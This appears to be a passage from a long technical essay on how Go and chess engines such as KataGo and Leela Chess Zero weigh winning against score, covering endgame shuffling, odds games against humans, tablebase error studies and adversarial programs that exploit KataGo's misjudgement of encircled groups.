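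The limit on the score reward prevents the overreaching described earlier. The first section compared a certain half-point win with a one-in-five chance of winning by 40. If KataGo's expected result is a half-point win, the risky move's possible gain and likely loss of points almost cancel. The choice then depends on the reward for winning, which averages +1 for the safe move and −0.6 for the risky one.

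### What the engines would give up

An engine whose objective includes points will reject some moves that give up points for a safer win. The next table applies each objective to two examples from the first section, assuming that the engine's estimates are correct. In the first, the leader gives up four points to settle the board. In the second, the losing side takes a gamble that loses five points on average.

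| Objective | Safety trade | Gamble when behind |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of winning | accepts | accepts |
| Average margin | refuses | refuses |
| Threshold of 0.01 percentage points | accepts | accepts |
| SAI with λ = 1, μ = 0 | refuses | accepts |
| SAI with λ = μ = 1 | refuses | refuses |
| KataGo with c = 0.5 | refuses | accepts |

KataGo does not make the safety trade because its evaluation values the four points at about 3.3 percentage points and the added safety at only 2.1. At this weight, it would give up at most about 2.6 points for that much safety, or 3.2 points at a weight of 0.4. If only the result matters, declining the trade is a small practical error, though it may not be an error at all if the engine has overrated its position and will need the four points later.

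### Positions that training leaves out

Besides the flat reward, engines play decided positions badly because they see few of them in training. In self-play, a program usually resigns when its estimated chance of winning falls below a fixed limit, which saves the time needed to finish a hopeless game. *SAI* reports that its self-play games usually ended this way and that the program hardly ever passed. AlphaZero also resigned in self-play. A network trained this way has to evaluate positions past the usual point of resignation by their resemblance to others it has seen. People often play on past that point, and so do engines against weaker opponents.

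KataGo plays every training game to the end. If the losing side's estimate stays below 5% for five turns in a row, the program searches less on each move to finish sooner. (The formula printed for the search limit would do the opposite, so the two limits seem to have changed places.) It also records fewer of these positions for training. With an estimated chance p for the losing side, it keeps each position with probability

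0.1 + 0.9 × p/0.05.

It therefore keeps all positions when the estimate is 5%, 55% of them at 2.5%, 28% at 1%, and 10% at zero. This stops hopeless endgames from filling up the training data while still including some of them. KataGo also trains on unusual margins in other ways, such as by drawing the komi from a much wider range than usual in 5% of games.

SAI used a different method to train on lopsided positions. It sometimes took a position from a finished game, changed the komi to give both sides an even chance, and started a new game from there. A side that was 20 points ahead on the board, for example, now had to keep all 20 to win, so the network learned to play such positions in games where every point mattered.

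Training on more games played to the end would not be enough to correct odd moves by an engine that counts only wins. Such an engine trains its policy network to imitate its search. In a decided position, all reasonable moves have nearly the same value, so the search mostly follows the policy network's own probabilities. The network then learns to repeat the probabilities it already had, good or bad. A reward for points gives the moves different values, so the network can learn which are better.

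The paper does not show how much each change contributed. Wu trained versions of KataGo without various components, but none of these runs restored resignation or removed only the reward for points. The run without score and ownership predictions needed about 1.65 times as much computation to reach the same strength. This agrees with the 2017 multi-labelled network result that predicting points makes an engine better at winning, whether or not it prefers to win by more.

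### KataGo far ahead and far behind

When KataGo is far ahead, nearly all moves that avoid disaster have the same chance of winning, so the score term determines which one it plays. It therefore keeps collecting points, and its slack moves should be fewer and smaller than AlphaGo's. It still gives up points when it estimates that the danger is great enough to justify the loss at the exchange rate above. Other lost points come from errors in predicting the score, which the formula can't prevent.

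When KataGo is far behind, the score term makes it try to lose by less. This discourages empty threats like those AlphaGo made against Lee, because such a threat can lose a point if the opponent answers it. But the score term also rules out some good gambles. At a weight of 0.5, KataGo gives up five points only if doing so raises its chance of winning by about four percentage points. It would therefore refuse to give up five points to raise its chance from 1% to 4%, although a player who cared only about the result should accept that gamble. KataGo tends to stay close and wait for mistakes, like a strong player who has given a handicap.

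The network can also change its style directly. Some of its layers combine information from the whole board, so its choice of move in one corner can depend on who is winning. Wu gives this as a reason for including them, since strong players choose simple moves when ahead and complications when behind. He did not measure how much of this behavior KataGo had learned.

All of this follows from the formula and settings published in 2019. The weight is adjustable, so a later version may value points differently. In *Can We Stop Calling Kata "scoreMean" Points?*, written some time after the paper, lightvector still described the quantity that KataGo maximises as one that "blends winning and score". KataGo is still widely used for study, and the analysis program KaTrain moved to KataGo 1.18.1 in August 2026.

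The margin that such programs display differs slightly from the one in the formula. KataGo originally showed users the average final score it expected from self-play, which depends on how the network plays out the rest of the game as well as on the position. Wu had noticed that some training runs produced slightly more aggressive networks than others, and that these differences added up to different scores by the end of the game. He explained in *Can We Stop Calling Kata "scoreMean" Points?* that he therefore planned to show how many points the position was from an even game. The search kept using the old estimate because he was not sure that the formula would still make sense with the new one.

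## Chess engines since 2018: aimless play in won endgames and resistance in lost ones

KataGo can collect points because Go has a score, but a chess game is only won, drawn or lost. Checkmate counts the same whether it comes on the next move or in a hundred moves, and whatever is left on the board. Chess engines modelled on AlphaZero learned only from the result, and from 2018 onwards their users saw them take far longer than necessary to finish won endgames.

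Most of the complaints concerned Leela Chess Zero, an open-source project whose volunteers donate computing power for self-play. Its program, Lc0, is adapted from the Go program Leela Zero. *On the Road to Perfection* (Haque, Wei and Müller, 2022) reports that in 2020 Lc0 surpassed the playing strength DeepMind had published for AlphaZero.

### Shuffling with the win in hand

Oliver Brausch, who writes the chess program OliThink, posted a typical game in *Leela (lack of) endgame technique*. On 8 May 2020 Lc0 played Stockfish 11, the strongest of the traditional engines, with three minutes for every 40 moves. Brausch considered Lc0 to be winning from move 40. On move 135 it promoted its last pawn to a rook instead of a queen. Eight moves later it moved the rook away from its knight and let the black king capture the knight. It then moved its king and rook aimlessly until it gave mate on move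 192.

King and rook can force mate against a lone king in at most 16 moves. Lc0 took 49 moves against Stockfish, which could have claimed a draw after 50.

Lc0's estimates help to explain this. Like AlphaGo, the program works with a value between −1 and 1, here called q, but it displays the value in pawns. Leela Chess Zero's *Lc0 v0.25 has been released* (2020) gives the conversion as

pawns = 0.9 × tan(1.5637541897q).

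Brausch's copy was slightly older and used a different formula, so the following figures are approximate. Lc0 displayed +41 when it abandoned the knight and +70 on the next move, which correspond to q = 0.991 and q = 0.996. The estimate should have fallen with the loss of the knight, but it rose slightly.

As in Go, a search can't reliably rank moves that all rate above 0.99. The displayed evaluation then fell to +7, or about q = 0.92, by move 183, when the draw was ten moves away. Presumably the search was now reaching lines that ended in the draw, so moves that made progress rated clearly higher than moves that didn't. Lc0 delivered checkmate nine moves later.

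In the thread *Leela endgame training*, a user reported that an early network played aimlessly in a basic queen ending even though it had access to tablebases. A tablebase that records only wins, draws and losses gives every winning move the same value, which removes even the small differences the network might have seen. One person who replied blamed the training, in which the project took the result of a self-play game from a tablebase once the game reached five pieces. Another participant, Eric Bonneau, wondered whether the network would still learn the final steps.

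The problem doesn't require a neural network either. A participant in *Leela (lack of) endgame technique* recalled that the MCTS version of Komodo, a commercial engine, also dragged out its endgames, and that its programmers blamed the combination of MCTS and tablebases.

People disagreed about whether the shuffling lost Lc0 any points. In *Does someone have any ideas how to improve the endgame play* (2020), a discussion on the project's mailing list, Dietrich Kappe called Lc0's endgame results good and its games "just ugly". Guillaume Le Blanc argued that giving away a piece can't lower an engine's rating if the result stays the same. A user called Jack Lo listed five games from the final of the Top Chess Engine Championship (TCEC) that Lc0 drew despite having a big advantage, which Stockfish's evaluation also showed.

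If both engines evaluated those positions correctly, Lc0 made real errors in them. But two engines can misjudge a position in the same way, and no tablebase exists for positions with that many pieces. Jack Lo also found that Stockfish solved 97 of 100 endgame puzzles and Lc0 only 74. Le Blanc replied that solving puzzles depends more on deep calculation than playing ordinary endgames does.

### A bonus for shorter wins

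A participant in the thread *Lc0 ... the GOOD and the BAD* suggested fixing aimless play in won endgames by having the search add a tiny bonus, around a thousandth of a point, to shorter winning lines. The search gives all winning lines the same value, so the bonus would break ties without affecting other decisions.

Version 0.25 of Lc0, released on 2 May 2020, added support for networks with an extra output, the moves-left head, which predicts how many half-moves remain in the game. The developers hoped it would reduce shuffling, both in play and in the self-play games used to train later networks.

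The search adds a bonus based on this prediction to each move's score. From the descriptions in Leela Chess Zero's *Engine parameters*, the bonus in a winning position is roughly

bonus = min(slope × half-moves saved, 0.03) × (1.65q − 0.65q²).

The second factor equals 1 when q is 1 and is less than 1 when q is lower. A move that lengthens the game gets a penalty, up to the same limit. In a losing position the engine instead favours moves that delay defeat, as Thompson's rook program did. Thompson's program had the exact distance, however, while Lc0 only estimates it.

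Suppose the slope is 0.0025 and q is close to 1. One winning move has an estimate of 0.992 and leaves the expected length of the game unchanged. Another has an estimate of 0.990 but shortens the game by eight half-moves, which earns it a bonus of almost 0.02. The engine prefers the second move, although the first has the higher estimate.

The limit of 0.03 equals 1.5 percentage points of expected score, so the bonus can outweigh only a loss smaller than that. The project's list shows the slope as 0.00, presumably because it rounds to two decimals. If so, the slope is below 0.005, and a move must save more than six half-moves to get the full bonus.

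The bonus applies only when q is above 0.8 or below −0.8. According to Leela Chess Zero's *Releases*, version 0.30.0 raised this threshold from zero and made the bonus take effect gradually. During early experiments, a post in *Lc0 soon to support chess960* suggested a limit of 0.9, a threshold of 0.3 and a slope of 0.009. With those values, saving 20 half-moves could be worth up to 0.18, six times today's maximum. The poster recommended trying these settings against weaker opponents.

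One reason for caution was Le Blanc's recollection that an earlier attempt to make Lc0's endgames look better had weakened its play. Tournament settings can still differ from the defaults, and the Leela Chess Zero project lists a limit of 0.1 for the TCEC season 21 final. The moves-left head remains part of the program, and *LeelaChessZero/lc0 v0.32.1* includes a correction to it.

### Two distances and the fifty-move rule

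A tablebase can measure progress exactly once progress is defined. *Distance to mate* is the number of half-moves until checkmate if the winner takes the shortest route and the loser the longest. *Distance to zeroing* is the number of half-moves until the next capture or pawn move, or until mate if that comes sooner. Captures and pawn moves reset the fifty-move count to zero, hence the name.

The two measures can differ on whether to give up a piece. In an invented position with White to move, White has a king on h5, a queen on g1 and a knight on g5, and Black has only a king on h8.

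White can mate in two moves. The knight gives check from f7, the black king has to go to h7, and the queen mates on g6, protected by the white king. But White can also move the knight to h7. The queen then covers the other two squares next to the black king, so Black's only legal move is to capture the knight.

| White's first move | Distance to mate | Distance to zeroing |
|---|---|---|
| Knight to f7 | 3 half-moves | 3 half-moves |
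| Knight to h7 | 7 half-moves | 2 half-moves |

White still wins after the capture but needs four moves in all instead of two. A program that minimises distance to mate keeps the knight, but one that minimises distance to zeroing must give it up, because the capture comes one half-move sooner than mate. Lc0 has an option, off by default, that restricts it to the winning moves with the shortest distance to zeroing.

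The seemingly wasteful measure has an advantage under the fifty-move rule. The shortest route to mate may include more than 50 moves without a capture or pawn move, while a longer route with an early pawn move stays within the limit. Let n be the number of moves White has already made since the count last returned to zero, and d the number White still needs to reach mate or another zeroing move. White can force the win in time only if

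n + d ≤ 50.

Suppose that White has king and rook against king, has used 30 of the 50 moves allowed by the fifty-move rule, and needs 12 more to checkmate. White can waste up to eight moves. If it wastes all eight, it has used 38 moves and still needs 12, so one more waiting move brings the total to 51 and turns the win into a draw.

An engine that has learned little about the fifty-move count can't tell a harmless delay from one that turns a win into a draw. Kappe trained a separate network, Ender, on endgames alone. In *Leela endgame training*, he reported that the most helpful change was to start a tenth of its training positions with a random number of half-moves already on the count. Its estimates for drawn endgames then fell from around 2.5 pawns to 0.2.

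### Testing every position

Researchers can also use the tablebases to count real errors. Haque and colleagues tested Lc0 on all the non-trivial endings with three or four pieces, including the kings. They used the 20.7 million won and drawn positions in which a move could change the result. They counted a move as a mistake only if it did change the result, so moves that only delayed a win counted as correct.

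They compared two networks from the same training run. The weak one came from very early in the run, after 60 updates, and the strong one was the best available in May 2021. Each chose moves in two ways, by playing the policy network's most probable move without searching and by running the full program with 400 simulations per move. These are the totals for all the endings.

| Network | Policy alone | With 400 simulations |
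|---|---|---|
| Weak | 2,062,448 errors (10.0%) | 171,949 (0.83%) |
| Strong | 47,586 (0.23%) | 714 (0.003%) |

With the strong network and a small search, Lc0 made about one error in 29,000 positions, all in endings with four pieces. The next table shows the strong network's error rates in percent for three of these endings, with both small and larger searches.

| Ending and correct result | Policy alone | 400 | 800 | 1,600 |
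|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queen against queen, win | 0.296 | 0.0032 | 0.0016 | 0 |
| Queen against queen, draw | 0.027 | 0.0005 | 0.0008 | 0.0005 |
| Queen against rook, win | 0.153 | 0.0014 | 0.0004 | 0 |
| Queen against rook, draw | 2.01 | 0.029 | 0.014 | 0.0012 |
| Pawn against pawn, win | 0.439 | 0.010 | 0.0033 | 0.0015 |
| Pawn against pawn, draw | 0.445 | 0.0062 | 0.0015 | 0.0003 |

Lc0 handled draws more accurately than wins in many of the endings. The main exception was queen against rook, where only 3.4% of positions are drawn, so the network had probably seen few drawn examples. The policy alone also did worse at distances from the result where there are few positions. With 400 simulations, all the remaining errors in queen against rook occurred far from the result.

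More search usually helped, but a small search could make things worse. In one won position, the policy network gave the winning pawn move a slightly higher probability than a king move that only drew, but the value network rated the king move higher. The search followed the value network and chose the king move at every setting up to 1,600 simulations. From about 2,700 simulations, it chose the pawn move.

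Another won position offered two winning king moves and one that drew. The value network rated the drawing move at 0.91 and the higher-rated winning move at 0.85. Lc0 needed about 12,000 simulations to choose a winning move. An observer who could see its estimates would have thought that the drawing move also won safely and that the choice was unimportant.

### Stockfish on the same kind of test

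*Stockfish or Leela Chess Zero*, a 2023 follow-up by Sadmine, Husna and Müller, compared Lc0 0.29 with Stockfish 15.1. It used 17 endings with three to five pieces and sampled 1% of the five-piece positions, which gave 18.4 million won and drawn positions.

| Network with no added search | Errors in won positions | Errors in drawn positions |
|---|---|---|
| Stockfish | 1.47% | 1.67% |
| Lc0 | 1.32% | 1.07% |

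Lc0 had lower overall error rates, but Stockfish did better in the three-piece endings and most of the five-piece ones. Both engines failed to win some positions despite an enormous advantage. With queen and rook against a single pawn, Stockfish failed to win 0.26% of its won positions and Lc0 1.14%. White was attacking the pawn in 87% of the positions Stockfish got wrong in this ending and 57.5% of those it got right.

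Sadmine and colleagues then let both engines search up to 400 positions in parts of three endings where the engines had clearly differed. Both made far fewer mistakes, and Lc0 stayed ahead by a smaller margin.

The comparison between the engines is less reliable than the counts. Stockfish's network evaluates positions and doesn't propose moves, so it has no policy in Lc0's sense. The researchers also set both engines to a rating of 2850, the highest available for Stockfish. If they used Stockfish's built-in strength limit, which makes it deliberately choose weaker moves, the test understated what Stockfish can do.

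### What exact results can settle

In the chess tests, a tablebase gives the true result after every move, so deciding which mistakes mattered doesn't depend on another engine's evaluation or the observer's strength. A Go reviewer who marks every loss of three points still has to decide which of them mattered. Some Go endgames also have exact solutions, and *Analysing KataGo* (2024) tests KataGo against a solver on such positions, but most reviews of Go games have no such standard.

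These studies show that a modern engine very rarely makes real errors in small endings once it searches. This doesn't establish that its slack moves are safe in general, because most games are decided with far more pieces on the board than tablebases cover.

The tests also don't account for the fifty-move rule. Sadmine and colleagues set the move count to zero in every position, and Haque and colleagues left for future work how often delays would reach the fifty-move limit. On such a test, all 49 of Lc0's moves with king and rook could count as correct, and so could the delaying moves that kept Browne from winning his first game against Belle.

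Like Anderson and colleagues, both studies leave out lost positions, so they can't show how well an engine defends.

### Telling the engine that its opponent is weaker

In the 2020 mailing-list discussion, Warren D. Smith described a TCEC game in which Lc0 gave up its queen in a drawn position. If the game was still a draw, the move did not change the result. But Smith thought that if he had kept the queen, he would have had reasonable chances of beating a fallible player like himself, and that Lc0 had given up those chances. He called this an "assuming your opponent is perfect" flaw. He proposed training the engine in games where one side has less time, so that it would face weaker and stronger opponents as well as equal ones.

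Jansen had argued that saving a lost game requires a model of the opponent's mistakes. Lc0's developers added a simple one in July 2023. Leela Chess Zero's *The Lc0 v0.30.0 WDL rescale/contempt implementation* (2023) describes a setting that adjusts the network's estimates of a win, a draw and a loss to the players' strengths. The user enters a rating for the engine and its rating advantage over the opponent, called *contempt*. Ratings use the Elo scale, on which a 250-point advantage gives an expected score of about 81% from an even position, and a 500-point advantage about 95%.

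An invented example shows why this matters to a player who has started a piece down. Let m be the evaluation of a position, on a scale where +1 means a 50% chance of winning, and let s measure how uncertain the result is. Suppose that

P(win) = 1/(1 + exp((1 − m)/s)) and P(loss) = 1/(1 + exp((1 + m)/s)).

The engine can choose between a stubborn defence with an evaluation of m = −3 and a worse move with m = −3.5. Against an equally accurate opponent, with s = 0.4, the expected scores are 0.3% and 0.1%, counting a draw as half a point, so the choice makes almost no difference. If the opponent makes more mistakes, so that s rises to 1 and both evaluations rise by 2.5, the expected scores become 40% and 31%, and the stubborn defence is clearly better.

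Dynamic komi has a similar effect to contempt, but it changes the score that the engine counts as a win, whereas contempt changes the assumption about how well the two sides will play.

Lc0 also seeks sharper positions the larger the rating difference it is given, as the grandmaster Matthew Sadler explains in *Setting up WDL Contempt for Leela in Nibbler*. A complicated level position is worth more than a dead drawn one against an opponent likely to make mistakes in it, because the dead drawn position is worth only half a point against anyone.

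The contempt adjustment changes the values but not the policy network, which still proposes moves as if the players were equal. The Leela Chess Zero project therefore advises searching at least 10,000 positions. It also warns that too much contempt leads to overplay, and suggests raising the moves-left threshold to 0.9 or 0.95 in extreme cases. Otherwise, contempt might presumably raise the engine's estimate enough that it starts trying to shorten a game it has not yet won.

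### Starting a piece or more down

On 9 November 2023, the Leela Chess Zero project put a version called LeelaKnightOdds on the chess site Lichess. It starts without one of its knights and plays anyone who challenges it. According to the project's *Play with knight odds against Lc0 on lichess* (2023), its search used assumed ratings of 3300 for itself and 2800 for the opponent. The developers expected it to perform at about 2600 in games with five minutes per player and three extra seconds per move, and to have more difficulty in longer games.

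Leela Chess Zero's *The Leela Piece Odds Challenge* (2024) reports that with contempt alone, play got worse quickly as more pieces were removed. Missing bishops caused particular trouble because the network seemed to evaluate some positions as if the bishops were still there, neglecting the pawn weaknesses their absence created. A more accurate assumption about the opponent can't remove these evaluation errors.

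The next step was to train a network for odds games. *Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games* (Marcogio9, 2024) describes knight-odds games between the existing Lc0 version with contempt and an engine that imitated strong human play. The new network learned from these games, so both its policy and its values could adapt to the missing knight and to the imitating engine's mistakes. A commenter under *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* wrote that only knight and queen odds had received such training, with Lc0 playing White. The network has to generalise to other odds.

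On 2 November 2024, Marcogio9 reported an unofficial 18-game match between the new version and the grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman. Each player had 15 minutes plus 10 seconds per move. Lc0 started each game without one of its knights, and it won 14 games, drew two and lost two. According to Marcogio9, the best earlier result at these odds and this time control was by the engine Komodo Dragon, with three wins, eight draws and ten losses in three matches against grandmasters. Lc0 scored 83% of the points and Komodo Dragon 33%, though against different opponents.

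The later reports cover larger odds but give fewer exact results.

| Date of report | What Lc0 gives up | Time control | Project's report or forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Rook | Rapid | Beats grandmasters by significant margins |
| December 2025 | Queen | Blitz | People need nearly International Master strength to break even |
| March 2026 | Queen, in return for a knight | Not stated | Winning the prize will probably take a player rated above 2700 |
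| March 2026 | Two knights | Not stated | The same forecast |

International Master is the title below grandmaster. The 2025 statements come from Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025), which also reports that the odds versions had played more than a million games, about 698,000 of them at queen odds. The 2026 forecasts come from Leela Chess Zero's *Leela odds challenges on Lichess queen for knight double knight odds* (2026). The prize goes to the first player to reach an overall plus score that includes at least ten wins. A strong professional who received a queen for a knight would lose hardly any games to another human, so even the forecast shows how much confidence the project had gained.

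Several things may make Lc0 look stronger than it is. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* suggests that people who start winning may move on to harder odds or stop, while those who keep losing play on. Lc0 also moves quickly, and people tend to copy its pace and play worse. Most of the million games were casual. The Lenderman match avoids the problem of people choosing when to stop only if its length was fixed in advance, and it involved only one human player.

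The networks also keep changing. *One million games by LeelaOddsBots* reports that the queen-odds version switched to a larger network in December 2025 and gained about 50 Elo points against other programs, so results from before and after the switch come from games against different networks.

### The opponent or the objective?

The odds games show that playing only to win doesn't force an engine to make empty threats when it is behind. Apart from the small moves-left bonus, Lc0 gets no reward for keeping material or losing slowly, yet it can start a knight down and beat a grandmaster in most of their games.

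The share of the improvement that comes from the assumed opponent is less clear. The special training changed that assumption, but it also exposed the network to thousands of unusual positions and improved its openings in them. Marcogio9 reports a large gain over the version with contempt alone but doesn't say how much came from each change. A cleaner test would have the same network play the same people with and without contempt. Another useful test would compare a network trained on odds games against an equal with one trained on odds games against an imitation of human play.

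Earlier Monte Carlo Go programs showed that assuming a fallible opponent isn't enough if the assumed mistakes are unlike those real opponents make. Lc0 without contempt has nearly the opposite problem in a lost position, because its search predicts such accurate replies that a stubborn defence scores hardly better than giving up another piece.

Contempt can also backfire against an equal opponent, as SAI's bonus points for the losing side did. With contempt set to 500 points, Lc0's evaluation assumes mistakes that a player of its own strength would not make, so it may reject a solid defence for a move that invites them. That is a practical error against an equal opponent, although the same move may be the best chance against a grandmaster with ten minutes left.

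## Positions that only seemed settled, 2022 to 2026

An engine can safely give up points only if the game really is won. AlphaGo's estimate of about a 70% chance of winning at move 79 against Lee Sedol showed that a strong engine's assessment can be wrong. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) deliberately and repeatedly induced such errors in KataGo. In most of the games KataGo lost, it had rated its chance of winning above 99%.

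### An opponent trained against one engine

Wang and colleagues trained an adversary program to beat a fixed copy of the strongest KataGo network then available. The program started from random play and learned only from its own moves, because they wanted it to exploit KataGo rather than imitate it.

The adversary's search differed from ordinary MCTS mainly in how it predicted its opponent's replies. An ordinary program uses its own network for this, whereas the adversary used KataGo's policy network. This gave it a model of KataGo's mistakes that was nearly exact when KataGo played without searching and less accurate when it searched. Anyone who can run a copy of an engine can use this method against it.

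The adversary began training against early, weak KataGo networks, because a random player learns little from a strong opponent. Once it won often enough, it moved on to a stronger network. In the later training run, KataGo also used more and more search.

The stronger of the two adversaries described below played Go at a novice's level. It played more than 2,300 public games on a Go server and ranked around 17 kyu, and one of the researchers, also a novice, beat it.

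### Passing too early

A game of Go ends when both players pass in a row. The first adversary claimed one corner and scattered stones across the rest of the board, where KataGo could easily have captured them. KataGo passed, the adversary passed too, and the adversary won when the board was scored. It won 99.9% of its games when KataGo played without search, and its training took 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo.

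The researchers examined KataGo's estimates in 250 of these games. After its last move, KataGo always rated its chance of winning above 99.5%, and it expected to win by 134.5 points on average. It won three games. In the others it passed, and the average result was a loss by about 86 points.

Human players would call these games wins for KataGo, because they normally agree on which stones are dead and remove them before counting. The researchers used a version of the Tromp–Taylor rules, which computers can apply without such agreement. With few exceptions, stones left on the board count as alive, and an empty area earns nothing if it touches stones of both colours. The adversary's scattered stones therefore cancelled most of KataGo's territory. Critics suggested that KataGo had passed because its training or settings made it follow human custom.

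Wang and colleagues reply that they had switched off every option that makes KataGo follow human custom. KataGo's network receives the scoring rules as part of its input, and KataGo lost under a set of rules it had trained on at least as often as any other.

The reply answers the objection about the rules, but the result shows only that KataGo misjudged the consequences of passing, not that it misread a fight. The exploit also depended on KataGo hardly searching, and it stopped working once KataGo had 32 playouts per move. *Adversarial Policies Beat Professional-Level Go AIs*, an earlier version of the study, relied on this exploit alone, so the objection mattered more then.

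The researchers then prevented KataGo from passing until only pointless moves remained. With this change it won every test game against the first adversary, so KataGo had probably been winning in the original positions until it passed. But the ban created a new weakness. In one position KataGo could have passed and won by 8.5 points, but the ban forced it to play a move that lost its own stones, and it lost the game by 25.5 points.

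### The encircled group

The researchers then trained a second adversary against this modified KataGo, and it found a weakness unrelated to scoring. The adversary lets KataGo surround a small group of the adversary's stones. KataGo's surrounding stones form a closed loop, which the adversary slowly encircles from outside and captures.

In one game the researchers describe in detail, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at above 90% before move 10. The adversary began placing its small group at move 20 and started the encirclement around move 74. Until move 189, KataGo could have saved the loop with a simple move and won by a huge margin. The researchers think even someone who had played Go for only a few months might have found that move. KataGo played elsewhere and lost the loop.

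The next table gives the second adversary's results against KataGo without the ban on passing. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo without search plays like a weak professional, and that it plays better than any human when it uses more than about 128 playouts per move.

| KataGo's playouts per move | Games | Won by the adversary |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
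| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

At 10 million playouts, a single move takes more than an hour on a powerful home computer.

KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of a game it lost. The estimate often dropped sharply only one move before its group was captured, long after the group could have been saved. An observer watching only the estimate would have had no warning until then, though a fairly weak player could have seen the danger on the board.

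David Wu has suggested an explanation. A group stays on the board as long as it has a liberty, an empty point next to one of its stones. Wu thinks the network passes information from stone to stone and can't detect when that information has gone all the way round a loop. The network would then count the same liberties several times and rate the group as very safe. In a small experiment that fits this explanation, the researchers changed one or two stones to break a loop. This hardly affected the real position, but the evaluations of many KataGo networks changed dramatically.

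Search corrects the mistake only if it reaches the capture, as with the horizon effect in early chess programs. The researchers took ten games KataGo had lost and let it search longer at its last chance to save each one. It chose a losing move in all ten with 1,600 playouts, but found a winning move in five with 50,000 and in eight with 500,000. However, an adversary trained against deeper search learned to set longer traps, and the average distance from the last chance to the capture rose from 6.4 moves to 8.4. In five positions from games against KataGo with a million playouts, KataGo still chose a losing move with a billion.

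Several Go engines have this weakness, and human players can exploit it too. Kellin Pelrine, a member of the team and an expert Go player, learned the method from the game records and won, without computer help, 14 of 15 games against the strongest KataGo program on a public server. He also beat Leela Zero, and other people have since beaten several more engines in the same way.

### Attempts to repair KataGo

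From December 2022, Wu started about 0.08% of KataGo's self-play games from hand-picked positions with such loops. By May 2023 the original adversary almost never won. Wang and colleagues then trained it further against the improved networks, and it won 47% of games against KataGo with 4,096 playouts and 17.5% with 100,000.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested later versions of this defence and two others in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). In one, KataGo trained against the latest adversary and the adversary then trained against the new KataGo, for nine rounds. The other was a Go engine trained with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. KataGo uses a convolutional network, which builds up information about the board from neighbouring points, and Wu had suggested that this might cause the trouble with loops.

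| Defended engine | Playouts per move | Won by a newly trained adversary |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | 512 | 91% (not a loop attack) |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after the arms race | 512 | 81% |
| KataGo after the arms race | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences worked against the attacks the engines had trained on. After the arms race, KataGo usually beat all the earlier adversaries if it had at least 16 playouts. But new adversaries found loops that differed in size, place or filling. A human player would hardly notice these differences, which suggests that KataGo had learned to recognise particular loops rather than to judge loops in general. The adversary that won 81% of games had used less than 5% of the computation used for the defended engine, but it won only 4% when KataGo had 4,096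 playouts.

In the attack in the first row, KataGo needlessly gives away two stones, as if it could then capture one back. The rule against repeating an earlier position forbids the recapture, and a group of the adversary's that had seemed dead survives. Giving away the stones loses the game, though to someone watching it would look like one more slack move by an engine that is far ahead.

Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause, because the transformer failed too. An engine that only plays copies of itself may never have to learn what happens when an opponent builds a loop on purpose. This is an argument by elimination, and they acknowledge that a much deeper transformer might do better. They also cite a 2024 study of a network that combined both designs, which handled a set of loop positions better than a similar convolutional network but still made mistakes.

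The newest KataGo network in these tests dates from May 2024, so the win rates may not apply to 2026 networks. However, the warning by Cerioli and colleagues about misleading positions is from 2026.

### What a rating of 99% means

An engine's win probabilities are *calibrated* if they match the results, so that, for example, it wins about 99 in 100 of the positions it rates at 99%. In the 2017 forum thread with posts by Spight and Novack, Spight proposed checking this by having a program rate positions from professional games, for instance after move 100, and comparing the ratings with how often each side won. He had not run the test, but his impression was that programs underrated the leader's chances late in the game, so that one could profit by betting on the leader at the program's odds.

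Suppose that an engine passes such a test and wins 99% of the ordinary positions it rates at 99%. Suppose also that one in 10,000 of the positions with this rating contains a loop, and that the engine wins only 5% of those. Its overall record is then

0.9999 × 0.99 + 0.0001 × 0.05 = 0.9899,

or 98.99%. The test would need results from about 10 million independent games to separate this from 99% by three standard errors.

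An opponent who knows about loops doesn't choose positions at random. If that opponent can produce one in 95 games out of 100, the engine's record becomes

0.05 × 0.99 + 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.097.

It now wins fewer than one game in ten, with the same network and the same ratings. How often dangerous positions arise depends on who is playing, and a calibration test measures only the mix of positions in its sample. KataGo's history fits this. People had used it widely since 2019, but Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited either weakness before they did.

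For the same reason, their win rates are weak evidence of how often KataGo is wrong in ordinary games. Against an opponent who isn't trying to build a loop, a rating of 99% may be accurate.

### Would a bigger lead have helped?

Points that seem useless may matter if an engine's estimate is wrong. In the same thread, Robert Jasiek argued that AlphaGo's reading has holes, and that it should keep every point it can so that it is better placed when one of them leads to a mistake. On this view, a slack move is a practical error even if the engine's win probability doesn't change, because that estimate doesn't account for the engine's undetected mistakes.

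Some games support him. Uberdude described one in which Zen, by then as strong as top professionals, led Park Junghwan by about the value of komi. Zen gave up part of the lead, probably because it still evaluated the position as winning. It then misjudged some dead stones near the end and lost. Confusion over the komi and the scoring rules also played a part, so the points it gave up might not have saved the game.

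A few points help more against small mistakes than large ones. As an invented example, suppose an engine has misread something small in 10% of the games it rates as winning. These mistakes lose four points on average, and larger ones are exponentially rarer. In another 1% of those games, it has missed the capture of a group worth at least 60 points.

| Apparent lead | Games lost through small misreadings | Games lost through the capture |
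|---|---|---|
| 13 points | 0.4% | 1% |
| 10 points | 0.8% | 1% |
| 7 points | 1.7% | 1% |
| 4 points | 3.7% | 1% |
| 1 point | 7.8% | 1% |

An engine that lets a ten-point lead shrink to one loses nearly ten times as many games through small misreadings. Jasiek's argument is sound for these games, but it fails for those lost through large misreadings, where even thirty extra points would not change the result.

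The attacks on KataGo belong to the second kind. Pelrine gave the KataGo program on the server nine handicap stones in one game and still won. At Baudiš's figure of about 14 points per stone, that was a head start of roughly 125 points. KataGo's objective also rewards it for keeping points, so it had less reason than AlphaGo to let its lead shrink. An expert on the team reviewed a sample of games from the second adversary's training and found that every win against the modified KataGo came from a capture KataGo had misjudged, rather than from KataGo playing too cautiously.

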